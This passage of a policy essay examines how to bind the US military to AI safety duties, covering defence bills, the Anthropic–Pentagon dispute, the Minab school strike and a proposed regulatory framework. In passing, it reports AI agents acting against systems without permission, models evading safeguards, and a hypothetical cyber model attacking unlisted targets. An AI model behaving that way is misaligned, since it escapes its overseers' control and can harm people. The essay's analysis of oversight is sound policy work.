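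The directive can bind a colonel who wants to field a new drone, but it does little to restrain the department's leaders, because the secretary can rewrite it without asking Congress.

### The fiscal 2027 defence bill

In June the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the 2027 defence authorisation bill, which would put much of the directive into law. A defence secretary would then need Congress's approval to drop those requirements. The committee's Republican majority accepted the text, which largely follows a bill by two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons.

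According to the Arms Control Association, the draft would spell out what human judgement requires. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene and shut it down, with a fail-safe that restores manual control. The system would have to give them enough data to monitor it, and keep records of the data and logic it used to select targets. The committee would also forbid DoD to use AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but it also urged DoD to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and AI.

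The draft would create a central store of reports on failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Including near misses would make it stricter than civilian law. Schwab and colleagues cite research that found neither SB 53 nor the EU AI Act requires developers to report them. Reports of near misses are useful because near misses are more common than accidents, as they were near Washington before the 2025 collision.

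The House Armed Services Committee's bill would go further on software that recommends targets by making DoD extend Directive 3000.09 to mission planning and target selection. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute called this a "big change". The committee's summary of draft provisions also lists a programme for reporting AI incidents and a framework for deploying new models quickly.

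According to Small Wars Journal, Kelly's contribution to the Senate text would in effect override the presidential memorandum by preventing DoD from removing people from the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to attacking it. This may overstate its effect, since the existing directive already allows some weapons to choose their own targets and the committee's text largely keeps that approach. Kelly voted against the whole bill, partly because of its cost, but the committee approved it 18 to 9.

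By mid-October, the House had passed its version of the bill, but the Senate's had only cleared committee, according to Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*. A week later, the Center for American Progress urged Congress to put strong safeguards in the final bill, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*. The provisions will bind DoD only if they survive negotiations between the two chambers and the president signs the final bill. Even then, DoD's own officials would do the testing, so the bill would narrow the exemptions but not close the enforcement gap.

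### Duties on suppliers

DoD buys its most advanced models from private companies, so duties on those companies can affect the armed forces indirectly. Schwab and colleagues note that developers set a model's capabilities during training, and that every system built on the model inherits them. Those systems often inherit the model's faults too. In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute reported 19 occasions, across ten test runs, when AI agents acted against real systems or people without permission. If a developer finds and corrects that behaviour to comply with European law, an army that buys the same model also benefits.

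The Trump administration also works through suppliers, but relies on voluntary commitments. Companies made these commitments in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI in general, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in November. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reported the first deadlines. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later, so the companies must choose auditors before they know what standards those auditors will apply.

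These audits could improve the models DoD buys, but they cover the supplier, not DoD. An auditor may confirm that a company tested its model carefully without learning that a targeting office uses the model for something the company never tested. A supplier can try to prevent such uses by restricting them in its contract.

### Anthropic and the limits on Claude

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, signed a DoD contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025. It wanted assurances that DoD would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. DoD wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

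Anthropic and DoD failed to agree. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that in February Trump and Hegseth accused the company of endangering national security and designated it a supply chain risk. DoD could then remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it on defence work. Within hours of the break, OpenAI announced its own agreement to put models on DoD's classified networks.

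Anthropic sued in two courts because DoD had designated it a supply chain risk under two different laws. In August a federal judge in California ruled that one designation was "unlawful retaliation" for the company's criticism of DoD. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reported that the judge found no meaningful threat to national security in the company's products. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that DoD "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude so that it would not perform national security work the contract allowed. Anthropic disagreed with the ruling and was considering a further appeal.

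The government has a good argument that elected officials, not a software company, should decide how the armed forces fight. A commander also needs to know that a supplier will not disable a system during a war. But a limit to lawful purposes is only as strict as the law, which leaves most military uses of AI to a directive that the defence secretary can change. Anthropic's two limits would have restricted some uses that Congress had not.

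Contract limits are a weak substitute for regulation, even when DoD accepts them. A supplier often cannot see what happens on a classified network. It can drop its limits to keep a customer, and if it keeps them, DoD can buy from a competitor. The public also has no say in the limits.

The June memorandum made it harder for suppliers to keep limits on how the government uses their AI. Agencies must ensure that no company can block, disable or materially change an AI system that the armed forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. They must also end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), from the law firm Crowell, interprets this as aimed at companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. An agency may keep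 such a supplier for up to a year if it needs to, but must tell two White House advisers in writing.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a strike killed many people at the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab.

Newsweek reported that about 120 children were killed. Alaska Native News' *Five Months After US Bombing of Iranian Elementary School* (2026) reports more than 150 children killed, along with over a dozen teachers.

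Reporters and the companies involved disagree about the part AI played in the strike. Newsweek reported in November that US officials blamed too much reliance on AI, outdated intelligence and warnings that were ignored. Maven, a targeting system made by the software company Palantir, helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that a human makes the final decision, and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike.

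These accounts could all be partly true. If a database still listed the school as a military building, the software would have repeated the mistake, and so would a person who checked the target against the same database. A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds. Many people would have shared the work, but that pace leaves little time to notice that a building's use has changed.

DoD is investigating its own strike on a school in Iran. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, which relied on CNN's reporting, calls the inquiry "independent". The inquiry began in March, and investigators interviewed service members who took part in the strike. It was in its final stages by 19 June, according to KABC's *Pentagon Nears Completion of Investigation Into Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). In July, members of Congress demanded the findings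 (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*).

DoD had still not released the investigation's findings by 26 November. The most detailed claims about them come from anonymous officials, and some were published by outlets with an obvious interest in the story. PressTV's *Pentagon probe finds ‘cascade of preventable failures’ behind US strike on Minab* (2026), from Iran's state broadcaster, cited officials involved in the inquiry who said the US had known within hours that it was responsible.

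Nine months is not unusually long for a complicated investigation; the National Transportation Safety Board took about a year to report on the 2025 Washington collision. But that board is independent of the Army and published its findings, whereas DoD decides what to publish about Minab and when. No outside safety body has a right to DoD's records. The victims' families are unlikely to get them through an American lawsuit, because the Federal Tort Claims Act excludes claims that arise abroad and claims over combat in wartime. Congress can subpoena documents if a committee's majority supports doing so.

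AI rules did not help much either. The EU and California laws do not cover military use, and Directive 3000.09 does not require its senior review for software that recommends targets to people. The Senate bill would require covered systems to keep records of how they selected targets. Investigators could use such records from Maven to learn whether the software proposed the school as a target and what the people checking it saw.

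### The UN decision on autonomous weapons

Governments have also started work on rules for the armed forces themselves. According to The Science Diplomat, after 13 years of discussion they agreed at a UN arms conference in Geneva on 21 November 2026 to begin developing international rules for autonomous weapons. Experts have two years to write a text.

The governments did not decide whether the rules would be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has resisted binding rules. The conference works by consensus, so either country could block a treaty. Even a binding treaty might not cover software like Maven, because the talks are about weapons that choose their own targets, while Maven proposes targets to people.

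## What it would take to bind militaries to AI safety duties

Ohio's environmental agency could sample the groundwater outside the Fernald uranium plant, and the plant's neighbours could sue and vote. Outsiders cannot test a classified AI model because it stays on a closed network, and no state agency has authority over it. The people it harms may live in another country and never learn that software was involved.

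### How far the comparison holds

Civilian safety rules can reach a model's supplier more easily than they can reach the military. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) lists eight companies that agreed in May to put their AI on DoD's classified networks, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. These companies also have civilian customers, so outside researchers can test many of their models. A fault in the public version of a model is probably in the military version too, unless someone has fixed it. But these tests can't reveal faults that arise when DoD retrains the model on classified data or uses it for something the supplier never tested.

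Outsiders might also measure computing power, since large models need a lot of chips. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) proposes limits on computing power for military systems only, on the hypothesis that scale is more closely related to danger in those systems than in general AI. Ankit Panda, a nuclear policy researcher, explained the difficulty with such limits in a paper for the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026). Inspectors know roughly how much plutonium or enriched uranium a bomb needs, but nobody can say how much computing power a dangerous model needs, because data and training methods matter too.

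*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works by researchers who looked to nuclear history for help with AI. Critics of the comparison object that software is harder to track than uranium and changes faster, that private companies lead AI development, and that no disaster like Hiroshima has made governments agree on the danger. Most of these objections concern international control, such as proposals for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency. They have less force within one country, where a regulator with a legal right of entry can inspect in person rather than detect activity from a distance.

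Hatz found the works on domestic safety rules fairly optimistic, but those works draw mostly on nuclear power, aviation, medicines and finance, where regulators already have authority over the operators. Military AI is more like the weapons plants. Their history shows how an agency behaves when nobody outside can make it comply, though it offers little help with testing a model.

Lawsuits will probably reveal less about AI than they did about the plants. Guariglia (2026) told a hearing in June that government secrecy keeps training data and decision-making processes from plaintiffs and independent reviewers. Fernald's neighbours were able to sue and get documents because they knew the plant existed. Someone harmed by a secret model may not know it exists, so inspectors matter more than courts for military AI.

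### Military safety standards and AI tests

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that armies have stricter safety tests than civilian AI developers. Under a long-standing DoD standard, MIL-STD-882, engineers must remove hazards where they can and reduce the rest to a defined level of risk. They must also show that a system meets its specification and works safely in realistic conditions. For some systems they write a safety case, like those for the Challenger 2 and the Nimrod, which covers a particular use in a particular setting.

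AI companies have borrowed some of this language, but Khlaaf and Myers West think the companies have emptied it of meaning. Companies test a model's general abilities and probe it for harmful answers, without specifying a use or an acceptable rate of failure. Aviation regulators, by contrast, approve a particular design against requirements for that kind of aircraft. A model's score on puzzles is weak evidence of how it will perform when choosing targets.

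Engineers in other fields express acceptable failure as a number. On one common scale, a system at the lowest safety level may fail up to once in every 10 times someone needs it, and a system at the highest level no more than once in 10,000. These numbers also determine how much testing is enough. If a system fails with probability *p* on each run, the chance of *n* clean runs in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below *p*, testers need that chance to be 5 percent or less, which takes about

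*n* = 3 / *p*

clean runs. That means 30 for a limit of one in 10, but 30,000 for one in 10,000. The runs must also resemble real use, which is difficult when an enemy is trying to create situations that nobody tested.

Khlaaf and Myers West also doubted that such models worked well enough for war. Models have improved a great deal since then, which weakens that part of their argument. Their point about testing still holds, because a more capable model will be used for more tasks, and each task needs its own tests. Khlaaf and Myers West put most of the blame on AI companies and research groups, but DoD's Task Force Lima, which studied how to evaluate these models for defence, also looked at general capabilities instead of starting from DoD's own safety standards.

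Congress could therefore begin by requiring DoD to hold AI to the standards it already applies to its other equipment, which DoD could hardly dismiss as civilian rules. Those standards wouldn't be enough, though. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists' roundtable described AI models as "spiky", meaning very good at some tasks and unexpectedly bad at others. They doubted that ordinary software testing would catch this, and wanted testers to evaluate the model together with the people using it.

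### Eight clauses

A safety standard needs a law to make it binding on militaries. The table lists clauses such a law might contain, each with the failure that suggests it. Bills and published papers on military AI already propose some of these clauses, and the rest are inferred from the older cases.

| Clause | Past failure | Already proposed | Inferred from the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit coverage | Ohio lost in 1992 because "person" left out the government | Rules that name DoD | A definition of "person" that includes agencies |
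| Penalties and power to stop a system | Agencies lost nothing by waiting until someone caught them | Suspending or removing systems | Punitive and coercive fines |
| Access for cleared inspectors | DOE refused to share drafts and internal reviews | Unannounced inspections | Automatic suspension if DoD refuses access |
| Incident reports with deadlines | The Navy never traced its missing fuel at Red Hill | Reports to DoD | Copies to an outside body |
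| Signed, temporary, reported exemptions | A security exemption for aircraft came to cover a routine flight | Written waivers and notice to Congress | Outside audits of their use |
| An overseer that survives vacancies | The nuclear safety board lost its quorum | None for military AI | All of it |
| Protection for staff who report | Steve Gough's employer reprimanded him over his mercury samples | Protected reports within DoD | Reports straight to the overseer |
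| Supplier duties after sale | DOE reimbursed contractors for their liabilities | Continuing reports to DoD | No reimbursement of fines |

The coverage clause should define "person" to include federal agencies throughout the statute, as the law on dangerous pathogens does. Congress also has to decide which systems to cover. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) suggests extra oversight for any system that depends on machine learning and is used in targeting or applying force, even if it only gives advice. That definition would include the targeting software that doesn't need senior review under DoD's directive on autonomous weapons. But it might miss cyber tools, which can do a lot of damage that no one calls force, so the clause should name them.

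Some military decisions should stay outside the law. The British Supreme Court's distinction in the Iraq cases is a reasonable place to start. The duties would apply to designing, testing and updating a system, but not to a commander's choices in combat.

Congress could authorize fines by reusing the wording of the 1992 Act on hazardous waste. But fines would probably deter less than they did with waste, because outsiders are less likely to find a violation. If the chance of detection is one in 50, a fine has to be more than 50 times what the violation saved to deter it.

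Requiring approval before a system enters use would be more effective. DoD would then have to produce the evidence, and the regulator would not have to detect violations. Hatz describes a similar proposal for civilian AI, under which developers must show that risks are below a set threshold.

Solomon's *Regulating LLMs in Warfare* proposes a committee that could inspect without warning, suspend systems and order their removal. Solomon calls the committee independent but puts it under DoD, with military leaders among its members. Britain's Defence Safety Authority has a similar arrangement, and a defence secretary could rewrite its charter. A regulator outside DoD, with powers Congress has written into law, would be harder to weaken.

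*Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) found that six democracies already have oversight bodies with access to classified material, though their statutes generally bar these bodies from examining particular operations while they are under way. That restriction is tolerable for safety tests because most of them come before an operation. It should end when the operation does, so that inspectors can examine a strike like the one on the school in Minab. The access clause should name drafts, test data and requests for exemptions, because DOE mostly based its refusals on a right to keep its discussions private. If DoD refused inspectors access, the system's approval would lapse until DoD relented.

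A House subcommittee's draft for the 2027 defence act has a usefully broad definition of an AI incident. According to Wiley Rein's *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed For DOD* (2026), it covers any event in which AI causes unintended harm, could foreseeably do so, operates outside its approved limits or performs much worse than it should. The law firm noted that the draft leaves unclear who has to report. Reports would go to an official the defence secretary picks. DoD could not simply file them away if it had to send copies to the overseer at the same time.

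Congress has done more on exemptions than on any other clause. The fiscal 2026 defence act already requires DoD to report waivers of its autonomous weapons directive. Senator Slotkin's bill would go further by requiring the defence secretary to personally sign a written waiver, according to congress.wiki's *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* (2026). The bill also provides for an unclassified notice within five days, though the details could go in a classified annex.

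Experts who spoke to Responsible Statecraft disagreed about that bill. Klare called its exceptions "very strict", while González thought its undefined phrase about "appropriate" human judgement was a loophole that could make the bill meaningless. They may both be right, because a strict waiver isn't much use if the rule is so vague that DoD can claim to comply without one. Expiry dates aren't enough either, because presidents can keep renewing an exemption, as they have done for Groom Lake since 1995. Congress could ask GAO to count the exemptions each year and check whether the reasons for them still apply.

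The overseer needs protection from vacancies. Just Security's *An Oversight Model for AI in National Security* recommended the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board as a model because it had reviewed some of the government's most secret counterterrorism programmes. That board lost its quorum in January 2025, when President Trump dismissed three of its members. The nuclear safety board lost its quorum around the same time. Congress could let members stay until their replacements arrive, and let a senior career official use the board's powers when it has no quorum. Congress could also give the job to permanent staff instead of a board, as it did for pathogens.

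*Who Can Say No?* (2026) describes a weaker body, a private foundation that would not depend on a president. It would ask AI organisations who controls their systems and publish its view of the answers. Its only power would be "to make going ahead without an answer visible". That might embarrass a company, but the foundation would have no right to see classified work.

The House draft would also protect troops, civilian staff and contractors who report AI problems in good faith. Wiley Rein pointed out that the protection for contractors is weak because it would bar only adverse contract action taken "on the basis of that report alone". DoD could nearly always find a second reason. Steve Gough's reprimand, for instance, was officially for insubordination. A better clause would make DoD prove that it would have taken the same action without the report.

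People with classified concerns also need to know whom they can lawfully tell. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* describes a rule for intelligence staff that would give an inspector general seven days to explain to a whistleblower how to approach the intelligence committees securely. The same rule could apply to military AI and include the new overseer.

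Senators Banks and Gillibrand introduced a bill in October that would cover AI companies with DoD contracts worth $100 million or more. As Vincent describes it, the bill would require these suppliers to report national security incidents, such as the theft of a model, within 72 hours of discovery, and serious vulnerabilities or worrying behaviour within seven days. They would also have to tell DoD about past cases of models evading safeguards or acting without a prompt, and certify every 90 days that their information was still accurate.

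The seven days would start when the company discovers that the problem is "material", so the company could to some extent influence when they start. The bill would send these reports only to DoD, which may not want to hear that a system it relies on is faulty. Under the June presidential memorandum, a supplier may also need the government's approval before it changes a model that the armed forces depend on. DoD should therefore have a deadline for accepting a safety fix or explaining its refusal to the overseer.

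### A cyber model that fails its test

Suppose a DoD cyber unit buys a commercial model and has it retrained on classified data so it can break into enemy networks on its own. The unit gives the model a list of permitted targets for each mission. Testers run 600 practice missions on a replica network, and in nine of them the model attacks a machine that isn't on the list.

The commander wants the model in six weeks, but its measured failure rate is 1.5 percent and the unit's limit is 0.1 percent. The unit plans about 2,000 missions a year, so it should expect 30 stray attacks a year at the measured rate, compared with no more than two at the permitted rate.

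Under self-regulation, the decision belongs to a programme manager who also answers for the deadline. The developer adjusts the model, the testers repeat the 600 missions, and nothing goes wrong. But 600 clean runs only show that the failure rate is probably below 0.5 percent, five times the limit. A cautious manager would order 3,000 runs, and the director of Naval Reactors probably would too. A manager under pressure could accept the risk and sign. DoD's autonomous weapons directive doesn't cover cyber tools, so DoD would not have to report this to Congress as a waiver. If the model later broke into a foreign hospital's computers, Congress might learn of it only after the hospital did.

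An advisory board with engineers who hold security clearances would probably notice that 600 runs are too few. It could write to DoD for an explanation, then make a formal recommendation. Unlike most of the nuclear board's letters, its letters would be secret, so any pressure would have to come from the few members of Congress who saw them. The unit could deploy the model while preparing a reply, much as NNSA went ahead with its fire exemption in Nevada. The letters would still be useful after an accident, because investigators could see who had been warned.

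A regulator able to stop work could refuse to let the unit connect the model to a live network. It would not have to insist on a better model, though. Suppose the unit adds a filter that blocks 95 percent of attempts to reach machines off the list. If the model still strays in 1.5 percent of missions, the combined failure rate is

1.5% × 0.05 = 0.075%

which is inside the limit. A person who checked every target and caught nine errors in ten would only bring it down to 0.15 percent, which is not.

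Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, recommend this kind of calculation for AI in nuclear command systems. They suggest keeping the risk of an accidental launch below one in 10 million a year, and object that a promise to keep humans in control sets no limit on that risk. Multiplying the safeguards' failure rates is only valid if the safeguards fail independently. If the filter relies on the same wrong address list as the model, it will let through the errors it was meant to stop.

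The regulator would therefore want 3,000 clean missions with the model and filter working together. If each mission takes 20 minutes and the unit has 50 replica networks, the runs would take 20 hours. Building the filter would take longer, and in the meantime the regulator could let the unit use the model to defend DoD's own networks. If an attack was imminent, the defence secretary could sign a 90-day exemption and notify Congress.

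The regulator could still miss a problem that its rules don't cover, as the pathogen inspectors did at Dugway. If the replica network leaves out a type of machine found on real networks, the 3,000 runs won't reveal any fault that such a machine would trigger.

### Leaks, delay, unsettled standards and rivals

Every additional person with access to a secret might leak it. Security clearances reduce that risk but don't remove it. Simmons-Edler and colleagues argue that governments can at least agree on testing standards without revealing sensitive details, because each would use its own staff to test its own systems.

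The records may be a bigger security risk than the inspectors. Solomon wants a central, encrypted log of all the military content and decisions that language models generate, with each output stored for at least five years. A spy who got into it would have an index to American military planning. An enemy could also learn from a database of AI failures how to cause more of them. It would be safer to keep detailed records at each unit, where inspectors could read them, and give the regulator only summaries.

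Delay is the most serious objection. The Army's laboratory at Fort Detrick needed about eight months to regain its full registration, and a cyber unit can't always wait that long. Khlaaf and Myers West reply that a rushed system can also be a military weakness, because commercial models give attackers new ways into the networks that use them. That's true, but it doesn't help a commander whose working system is waiting for approval, so the signed exemption is necessary. It leaves the final decision with an official who is responsible for both the risk and the mission, and who must give the reasons in writing.

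Approval could also make people overconfident. Hatz describes a model of technology races by Stafford and colleagues in which spending on safety can increase risk by encouraging faster deployment of immature systems. If commanders treat a certificate as proof that a model is safe for any job, they may use the model for jobs nobody tested it on. Each approval should therefore specify the use it covers.

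Critics can fairly say that nobody yet knows how to certify an advanced model. Regulators had a similar problem with nuclear reactors. At first they required particular safety features, such as backup systems, without calculating how likely an accident was, and the first major study to estimate the odds came out in 1975. By 1986 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had set a benchmark of fewer than one large radioactive release per million years of reactor operation.

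Commercial reactors operated under outside regulation throughout that period, so regulation can start before the science is finished. An AI regulator could begin with a few simple rules, such as requiring tests of a model for the job it will do. It could also specify when an update requires new tests, which Simmons-Edler and colleagues say DoD's directive leaves unclear. Saltini and Pan concede that nobody may ever be able to calculate the risk of using AI in nuclear command with confidence. If nobody can, that would be a good reason to keep AI out of nuclear command.

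American law would not bind China or Russia, which is a strong argument against rules that make a weapon less effective but a weak one against rules that prevent accidents. The Soviet Union never adopted American waste law, but that did not justify Hanford continuing to pour contaminated liquid into the soil. Rules that limit what a weapon may do are better suited to a treaty, although each side would need a way to check that the other was complying. Some of the works Hatz reviewed suggest tracking chips for this purpose, because chips are easier to count than software.

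### Would Congress pass it?

Earlier reforms mostly followed a scandal with American victims. Fernald's neighbours had senators who took up their case, and state attorneys general lobbied for years for the power to fine federal sites. The end of the Cold War also helped. By 1992, when Congress granted that power, DOE was already closing weapons plants, so the risk of slowing production mattered less.

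Congress also had civilian laws that it could extend to the government. There is no general federal law on AI safety yet, so a waiver of immunity would have little to apply to, though two House bills may change that. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported in July on the FRONTIER Act, which would require audits and transparency reports from developers. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) described a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. States or citizens may have to repeat the long argument over immunity if either bill becomes law without mentioning federal agencies.

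Some pressure for reform already exists. In September, a bipartisan group of House members called for immediate action after autonomous AI agents breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Camden 2026, *Bipartisan Lawmakers Press House Leaders on AI Risks*). By November, lawmakers from both parties had proposed a cyber and AI review board (DiMolfetta 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*). Relations between Congress and the Pentagon are also poor, which could make members more willing to put limits into law. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, attributes the poor relations to the Iran war and to firings of senior officers that some lawmakers consider political.

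But the incidents that alarmed the House were civilian. The worst known incident that may have involved military AI killed children in Iran, and no member of Congress represents their families. Competition with China is also intensifying, whereas competition with the Soviet Union had ended by 1992. Zaza Tsotniashvili, a professor in Georgia, told Small Wars Journal that Congress was responding to concern among allies as well as the public about civilian deaths with no clear human decision-maker. Allies can press for change, but they don't vote in American elections.

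Congress will therefore probably start with the clauses that keep control inside DoD. Incident reports and waiver notices impose little burden, and Congress can attach them to its annual defence act. In *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, Wilbanks and Chappell (2026) welcomed the Senate's first steps on military AI but found important gaps in civilian protection.

An outside regulator with power to stop a system is much less likely, at least until an accident harms Americans. Even in 1988, when the weapons plants were in the news and their neighbours were suing, Congress would agree only to an advisory board. Hatz's review suggests that any chance to create a regulator may be brief. Governments seriously discussed international control of nuclear technology between 1944 and 1951, but the Cold War ended those plans before anyone could carry them out. Supporters of a regulator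 would do well to draft a bill before an accident happens.
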